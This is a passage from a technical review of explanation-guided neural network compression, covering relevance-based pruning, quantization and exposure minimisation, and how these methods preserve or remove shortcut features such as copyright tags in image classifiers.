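If a strategy meant a unique internal circuit, there might be no definite answer to whether it survived compression. Méloux and colleagues note that people may not need a unique explanation to predict or control a network's behaviour. For detecting shortcuts, it is enough to define a strategy by the input features the network relies on.

We can make this definition precise for a chosen list of features $F$. Let $x_S$ be a version of image $x$ that contains only the features in the set $S$, and let $f$ and $g$ be the class scores of the original and compressed networks. Their strategies match on this image, within a tolerance $\varepsilon$, if

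$$|f(x_S) - g(x_S)| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } S \subseteq F.$$

For the toy detector, $F$ contains the outline, the texture and the tag, so the image has eight versions. The original and altered networks agree exactly on the four without a tag and differ by 0.36 on the four with one. Ten features would give 1,024 versions, so a researcher would normally test only single features and a few suspicious combinations. If compression only multiplies every score by the same factor, the researcher should rescale the scores before comparing them.

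This definition depends only on outputs, so a change to the circuit, such as splitting one hidden unit into two or moving a comparison from layer 9 to layer 4, counts as a change of strategy only if it changes the output for a tested input. The result doesn't depend on a propagation rule either, but it does depend on how the researcher edits the images, because a clumsy patch over a tag can itself affect the score.

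The test also can't cover a feature that nobody thought to list, though random images offer some protection. If 500 randomly chosen photographs show no difference above the tolerance, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.6% of photographs from the same source would show one. This bound doesn't apply to photographs from a new source, such as a photographer who signs every picture.

Looking inside the networks can suggest features to test. In the toy detector, comparing the weights would show that the tag's output weight had risen from 0.6 to 1.0, even if none of the test images contained a tag. In a real network, the changed weights would not be labeled, so the researcher would first have to find out which images activate the units they connect.

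## Compression guided by explanations

Relevance propagation assigns relevance to every hidden unit and weight as it works back to the pixels. An engineer can use these values to decide what to compress, instead of compressing first and comparing heat maps afterwards. Most such methods are meant to preserve whatever the network uses to classify a set of reference images. A few are meant to remove shortcuts, including ones nobody has noticed. Either way, the result depends on which images the engineer supplies.

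### Relevance as a pruning criterion

The method in *Pruning by Explaining* scores each convolutional filter by its average relevance over $n$ reference images:

$$\bar R_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_k(x_i),$$

where $R_k(x_i)$ is the relevance of filter $k$ on image $x_i$, added up over all positions in its activation map. Every image starts with a relevance of 1 for its correct class, so confident predictions don't count for more than hesitant ones. The method deletes the 5% of filters with the lowest scores, then recomputes the scores and repeats. The table compares it with magnitude pruning when the researchers fine-tuned the network after every step.

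| Network and task | Filters removed | Accuracy, unpruned | Accuracy, pruned by magnitude | Accuracy, pruned by relevance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-16, scenes | 55% | 88.6% | 82.1% | 84.0% |
| VGG-16, flowers | 70% | 82.3% | 71.8% | 74.6% |
| VGG-16, cats and dogs | 60% | 99.4% | 97.9% | 98.2% |
| ResNet-50, scenes | 55% | 88.3% | 80.2% | 85.4% |
| ResNet-50, cats and dogs | 60% | 98.4% | 97.0% | 98.0% |

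The advantage was much larger without fine-tuning. The researchers reduced ImageNet networks to three randomly chosen classes, using ten reference images per class. At the pruning level where the two methods differed most, pruning by relevance outperformed pruning by magnitude by 27 percentage points for VGG-16, 48 for ResNet-18 and 30 for ResNet-50. This makes sense because magnitude doesn't indicate which filters matter for the three remaining classes.

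The two criteria can remove almost entirely different units from a network. In small networks with 3,000 hidden units, the researchers compared the 250 units that each criterion would delete first. The two lists shared between 0.2% and 9.8% of their units, whereas two random lists would share about 8%. Both criteria nevertheless preserved the networks' decisions well, so similar behaviour after pruning doesn't mean that the same units survived.

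In *Pruning By Explaining Revisited*, Vakilzadeh Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) tuned the propagation rules for pruning and extended the method to a vision transformer. They again used three ImageNet classes with ten reference images each and did no fine-tuning. The table shows how much of each network they could remove while keeping 95% of its original accuracy.

| Network | Random pruning | Rule from *Pruning by Explaining* | Tuned rules |
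| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-16, filters | 6% | 21% | 26% |
| ResNet-18, filters | 5% | 18% | 41% |
| ResNet-50, filters | 5% | 27% | 45% |
| Vision transformer, attention heads | 47% | 44% | 66% |

The transformer experiment didn't include magnitude pruning because the earlier study had found it worse, so it doesn't show whether relevance also beats magnitude on transformers. The simplicity of the task also matters, because with all 1,000 ImageNet classes, ResNet-18 and VGG-16 could lose only a few percent of their filters before accuracy fell.

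The rules that give the best heat maps are not always the best for pruning. The epsilon rule makes noisy heat maps in deep networks but worked well as a pruning criterion, perhaps because adding up relevance over a whole filter averages out the noise. With a set of rules known to give faithful heat maps for the transformer, only 51% of the attention heads could be removed.

Whether pruning creates a shortcut can depend on how the method treats negative relevance. In the earlier example $\mathrm{ReLU}(h + c) - \mathrm{ReLU}(c)$, the second unit cancels the effect of the copyright tag $c$. On a horse image with the tag, this unit's relevance is −1 under the basic rule and 0 under the alpha-beta rule with $\beta = 0$, which *Pruning by Explaining* uses. Under either rule, removing the units with the lowest values first would delete it, unless it also supported another class. The output would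 then be $h + c$, and the tag would count as much as the horse's outline. Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues got their highest pruning rates by computing both positive and negative relevance and removing the units closest to zero first, which protects a unit like this one as long as others are closer to zero.

### Heat maps after relevance-based pruning

Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues also compared heat maps before and after pruning. They removed attention heads from the vision transformer, aiming to keep its accuracy on two breeds of corgi, and measured the cosine similarity between the two sets of maps over the validation images. With the tuned rules, the maps stayed similar up to higher pruning levels than with random pruning. With the rule from *Pruning by Explaining*, they began to change at even lower pruning levels than with random pruning.

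The change in the heat maps had a correlation of 0.99 with the network's loss of confidence, so in this experiment the maps added almost no warning beyond the confidence scores. The result covers only one network and two similar classes.

In the example image, a cat sits next to a corgi. The original network's heat map showed positive relevance on the dog's head and a little negative relevance on the cat. Pruning with the tuned rules removed the cat's relevance before it disturbed the dog's, so the cat no longer counted as evidence against "corgi". This small change of strategy is harmless for a network that only has to tell two breeds of corgi apart. But the method removed the cat's relevance because it mattered little to the score, not because the cat was the wrong evidence, so a watermark that contributed strongly to "corgi" would have stayed.

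### Relevance in quantization

ECQx, the method of Becking and colleagues, uses relevance to decide which weights to round to zero. For each weight $w$, it computes the cost of every available level and chooses the cheapest. For a level with value $\ell_c$ other than zero, the cost is

$$(w - \ell_c)^2 - \lambda \log_2 P_c.$$

The first term is the squared distance from the weight to the level, so minimising it alone would round the weight to the nearest level. In the second term, $P_c$ is the share of the layer's weights nearest to that level. A file can store common values with fewer bits than rare ones, and $-\log_2 P_c$ is the ideal number of bits, so this term favours common levels. The constant $\lambda$ sets its strength. Most weights lie near zero, so zero is the most common level and the term favours it most.

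The relevance term changes only the cost of zero, to

$$\rho R_w\big(w^2 - \lambda \log_2 P_0\big).$$

Here $R_w$ is the absolute relevance of the weight, scaled between 0 and 1. The method adjusts the relevance values so that the factor $\rho R_w$ is initially 1 for a weight of average relevance. A higher factor increases the penalty for setting the weight to zero, so the method tends to keep more relevant weights and set less relevant ones to zero.

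Suppose the levels −0.5, 0 and 0.5 hold 25%, 50% and 25% of the weights, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. Zero then needs one bit, and the other levels need two bits each.

| Weight | Relevance factor | Cost of 0 | Cost of 0.5 | Chosen level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.285 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0 |

Ordinary rounding would set both weights to 0.5. Favoring common levels moves the 0.3 weight to zero, but its high relevance moves it back to 0.5. The larger weight goes to zero because its relevance is low.

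Becking and colleagues repeat this assignment after every training batch, for 20 passes through the data. Because quantization-aware training keeps the full-precision weights, a weight set to zero can become nonzero again later. Computing the relevance made training 1.2 to 3.2 times slower.

The experiments tested VGG16 on CIFAR-10, a small dense network on spoken commands, and ResNet18 on PASCAL VOC 2012. Activations stayed at 16 bits. The compression column shows the reduction in file size after a further lossless coding step.

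| Network | Bits | Relevance term | Change in accuracy (points) | Weights at zero | Compression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG16 | 4 | Yes | −0.10 | 94.7% | 103-fold |
| VGG16 | 4 | No | −1.23 | 94.0% | 102-fold |
| VGG16 | 2 | Yes | −0.30 | 83.2% | 43-fold |
| VGG16 | 2 | No | −0.53 | 81.6% | 40-fold |
| Speech network | 4 | Yes | −0.34 | 80.5% | 29-fold |
| Speech network | 4 | No | −1.40 | 80.4% | 37-fold |
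| Speech network | 2 | Yes | −0.78 | 84.0% | 37-fold |
| Speech network | 2 | No | −0.52 | 77.6% | 33-fold |
| ResNet18 | 4 | Yes | −0.92 | 74.7% | 23-fold |
| ResNet18 | 4 | No | −1.66 | 74.9% | 24-fold |

Going from 32 bits to 4 makes a file only eight times smaller, and the rest of the 103-fold compression comes from the zeroed weights and the coding. Becking and colleagues found that going from 5 bits to 3 on VGG16 and the speech network did not necessarily make the file much smaller once most weights were zero. ResNet18 lost more than 5 points of accuracy at 2 bits.

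The clearest evidence for the relevance term is in the first pair of rows, where accuracy was 1.1 points higher with the term at the same file size. With less compression, VGG16 exceeded the original's accuracy by 1.55 points with the term and 1.37 without it, so most of that gain has another cause, such as the additional training.

Becking and colleagues report accuracy, sparsity and file size but do not compare input heat maps before and after quantization. Their study therefore shows that relevance can help preserve accuracy, but does not show that it preserves what the network relies on. PASCAL VOC would have been a good dataset for this comparison, since an earlier edition contained the tagged horses.

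The relevance term could also strengthen a shortcut. In the example above, a weight of 0.1 with a relevance factor of 4 would have a penalty of 0.44 at zero and 0.36 at 0.5, so it would become 0.5, five times its original size. If that weight carried the signal from a copyright tag, the tag's influence would grow, at least until further training corrected it.

### Mixed precision and object detection

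Relevance can also determine how many bits each weight gets. In *Compressing Deep Neural Networks Using Explainable AI*, Soroush, Raji and Ghavami (2025) delete filters with zero or negative relevance. They then give more bits to the remaining filters whose relevance is above their layer's median, and fewer to those below it. They tested this on a small dense network and artificial data with four classes.

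Pruning reduced the network from 8 MB to 3.3 MB and its accuracy from 94.1% to 91%. Mixed precision then reduced the network to 1.2 MB, with an accuracy of 90.5%. But giving every weight the same small number of bits reduced it to 0.82 MB, with an accuracy of 90.1%. Another mixed-precision version was larger (0.9 MB) and less accurate (89.8%) than this one, so the experiment gives little reason to prefer mixed precision. The paper's headline claim of a 42% improvement in accuracy doesn't follow from the results in its tables. Deleting every filter with negative relevance also risks removing a filter that cancels a shortcut, as described above.

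In *Explainability-Inspired Layer-Wise Pruning of Deep Neural Networks for Efficient Object Detection*, Shukla and Tapas (2026) score whole layers instead of filters. They multiply each activation by the gradient of the loss and add up the absolute values, which is simpler than relevance propagation. They then set the lowest-scoring 5% of layers to zero, without fine-tuning. The table gives mean average precision on a scale from 0 to 1.

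| Detector | Original | Pruned by magnitude | Pruned by attribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.158 | 0.157 | 0.156 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.152 | 0.150 | 0.147 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 0.153 | 0.153 | 0.150 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.152 | 0.155 | 0.148 |
| RetinaNet | 0.151 | 0.149 | 0.151 |

Magnitude pruning did better than Shukla and Tapas's attribution-based method on four of the five detectors, even though they computed the attribution scores from some of the same images they used for testing. They argue for their method partly on speed, but the zeroed layers still took part in the computation, so the reported speed changes, from a 14% slowdown to more than a doubling, look more like measurement problems than effects of pruning.

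### Removing what the accepted images did not use

*Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks* (Linhardt, Müller and Montavon, 2023) addresses the problem that heat maps can't reveal a shortcut missing from the available images. It considers a user who receives a network from someone else, along with a small set of images without the shortcut. The user agrees with all the predictions and explanations for these images. Since the user can't know what else the network responds to, the method weakens whatever the network did not use on these images.

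They call it Explanation-Guided Exposure Minimization. Let $a$ be the activation of a unit, $w$ its weight to a unit in the next layer, and $d$ a factor for the rest of the network, such that the relevance passing through the weight is $a\,w\,d$. The method chooses the new weight that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(a\,w\,d - a\,w_{\text{old}}\,d)^2 + \lambda\,(w\,d)^2\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the accepted images. The first term keeps the relevance close to its original value. The second penalises every weight, whether or not its unit was active. If $a$ and $d$ are independent, the solution is

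$$w = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a^2]}{\mathbb{E}[a^2] + \lambda}\; w_{\text{old}}.$$

A unit that was strongly active on the accepted images keeps nearly all of its weight, and one that was never active loses all of it.

The altered horse detector from the previous section, which classified a tag alone as a horse, shows the effect. Suppose all the accepted photographs show an outline and fur texture but no tag, so that the first hidden unit is always 0.9 and the tag's unit is always 0. With $\lambda = 0.09$, the first unit keeps 0.81/0.90 = 90% of its weight and the tag's unit keeps none. The output for an untagged horse falls from 0.90 to 0.81, still just above the threshold of 0.8, while the output for the tag alone falls from 0.90 to 0.

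Real units often respond to several features, so a unit that responds to the tag may also be active on clean images. A second version, PCA-EGEM, therefore applies the scaling to combinations of units. It uses principal component analysis to find the combinations that vary most over the accepted images, keeps those and weakens the rest. Linhardt and colleagues chose the strongest pruning that lowered accuracy on held-out clean images by no more than 5%.

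Linhardt and colleagues also tested a network that classifies skin lesions. Some photographs of one harmless type of lesion contain coloured patches, which medical staff most likely put there, according to BIFOLD's *Publication Highlight*, a summary by the researchers' institute in Berlin. When the researchers pasted a patch onto every test image, PCA-EGEM was the only method that improved accuracy by more than ten points over the original network, and it maintained accuracy on clean images. Retraining the network on the same clean images barely changed its accuracy on images with patches. Fine-tuning a pruned network on clean data may therefore not remove a shortcut either.

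The largest gain was with a language model that classified film reviews. In training, a quarter of the positive reviews ended with the sentence "But that's just my unrefined opinion." When the researchers added this sentence to every test review, accuracy fell from 92.4% to 50%, no better than guessing. After PCA-EGEM, accuracy was 90.1% on ordinary reviews and 88.8% on reviews with the sentence. In a test with pictures of mountain bikes, a grey frame around the picture was a weak shortcut, and no method improved accuracy on framed images.

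In most of these tests, every correctly classified clean image counted as accepted, so heat maps played no part in the selection. The final formula also uses only activations, not relevance. Heat maps mattered more in a test with a network that recognised blond hair in portraits, where the researchers accepted an image only if at least 75% of the absolute relevance fell roughly where the hair should be. Relevance maps on new images showed that the original network had treated shirt collars as strong evidence against blond hair, and that PCA-EGEM had greatly weakened this effect. The modified network recognised more of the blond men and blond people wearing neckties, but fewer of the blond people wearing hats or shown in blurry photographs. Hair is hard to see in those images, and the original network had probably relied on weaker cues.

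The method scales units down without deleting them, so a network gets smaller only if an engineer then removes the units that are close to zero.

### A subnetwork with fewer shortcuts

PRUSC, the method in *Out of Spuriousity*, deletes weights without using relevance. It relies on the finding that images with the same spurious feature often lie close together in the network's last hidden layer, even though the training labels don't mention that feature. When the researchers grouped face photographs into eight clusters using a network trained to predict hair colour, the clusters separated men from women slightly better than they separated hair colours.

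PRUSC keeps the weights fixed and learns which of them to delete. Its training loss combines the usual classification loss, a penalty for each weight kept and a contrastive loss, which pulls together images of the same class from different clusters and pushes apart images from the same cluster. A subnetwork that sorts faces by gender would have a high contrastive loss. After removing about half the weights, the researchers fine-tuned the rest on a tenth of the training images, chosen to balance the classes and clusters. Unlike the method of Park, Lee and colleagues, PRUSC doesn't have to find exceptions among the images that the network misclassifies.

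Accuracy in the worst group rose from 49.7% to 89.7% for hair colour and from 74.9% to 82.5% for waterbirds. For skin lesions it rose from 34.4% to 75.1%, although the worst group, cancerous lesions with coloured patches, did not appear in the training data. Further tests on hair colour with a smaller network separated the effects of pruning and fine-tuning.

| Pruning | Balanced fine-tuning | Accuracy in the worst group |
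| --- | --- | --- |
| None | No | 48.5% |
| None | Yes | 78.9% |
| Ordinary loss | Yes | 41.8% |
| With contrastive loss | No | 43.7% |
| With contrastive loss | Yes | 89.6% |

Balanced fine-tuning alone accounts for most of the improvement, and contrastive pruning adds about 11 points. The third row shows that the same fine-tuning worked far worse after ordinary pruning than on the full network, perhaps because pruning had already deleted the weights the network would have needed to use features other than gender. If so, correcting a shortcut before compressing the network would be safer than correcting it afterwards.

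### The choice of reference images

Pruning by relevance keeps the hidden units that are most relevant on the reference images, so the result depends on which images are chosen. In the original toy horse detector, the tag's hidden unit has a relevance of 0.54 on a tagged photograph and 0 on any other. If a fifth of the reference photographs carry the tag, as in PASCAL VOC 2007, the unit's average relevance is 0.108. If the detector also had a hidden unit that recognises a mane, and so few photographs showed a mane that this unit's average relevance was 0.05, pruning could remove that unit and keep the tag's. If none of the reference photographs had a tag, the tag's unit would have a relevance of 0 and would be pruned first.

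The same images would weaken exposure minimisation. With $\lambda = 0.09$, the tag's unit keeps none of its weight if no accepted photograph has a tag, 8% if one in a hundred has one and 64% if a fifth do. A feature that only resembles the shortcut may also protect it. When Linhardt and colleagues pruned more lightly, accuracy on watermarked images suffered in tests with cartons, and they suspect that some clean images contained features similar to the watermark. Printed text on a packet might be such a feature.

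Using very few reference images doesn't reliably avoid the problem. If a fifth of horse photographs have a tag, a random set of ten has an 89% chance of including at least one tagged photograph. If only one in a hundred has a tag, the chance falls to about 10%, and relevance-based pruning would probably remove the shortcut by accident. But it would also remove rare legitimate features, as the results for people in hats suggest.

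ECQx computes relevance on the training batches, the same data from which the network learned any shortcut. If the original network relies on the tag, training a student to match its heat maps, as Park, Yang and colleagues did, would teach the student to rely on it too. Engineers who know about a shortcut can edit it out of the reference images. Otherwise, they can collect images from a different source, where an accidental cue is less likely to recur, or group the heat maps with Spectral Relevance Analysis and exclude suspicious groups.

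The experiment proposed earlier, on networks trained with tagged horses, could also test the effect of the reference images. The researcher would prune two copies of each network by relevance, one using tagged reference photographs and the other using the same photographs with the tags edited out. The two copies might be equally accurate on ordinary test images, but if they behave like the toy example, only the copy pruned with tagged photographs would still need the tag to recognize horses.
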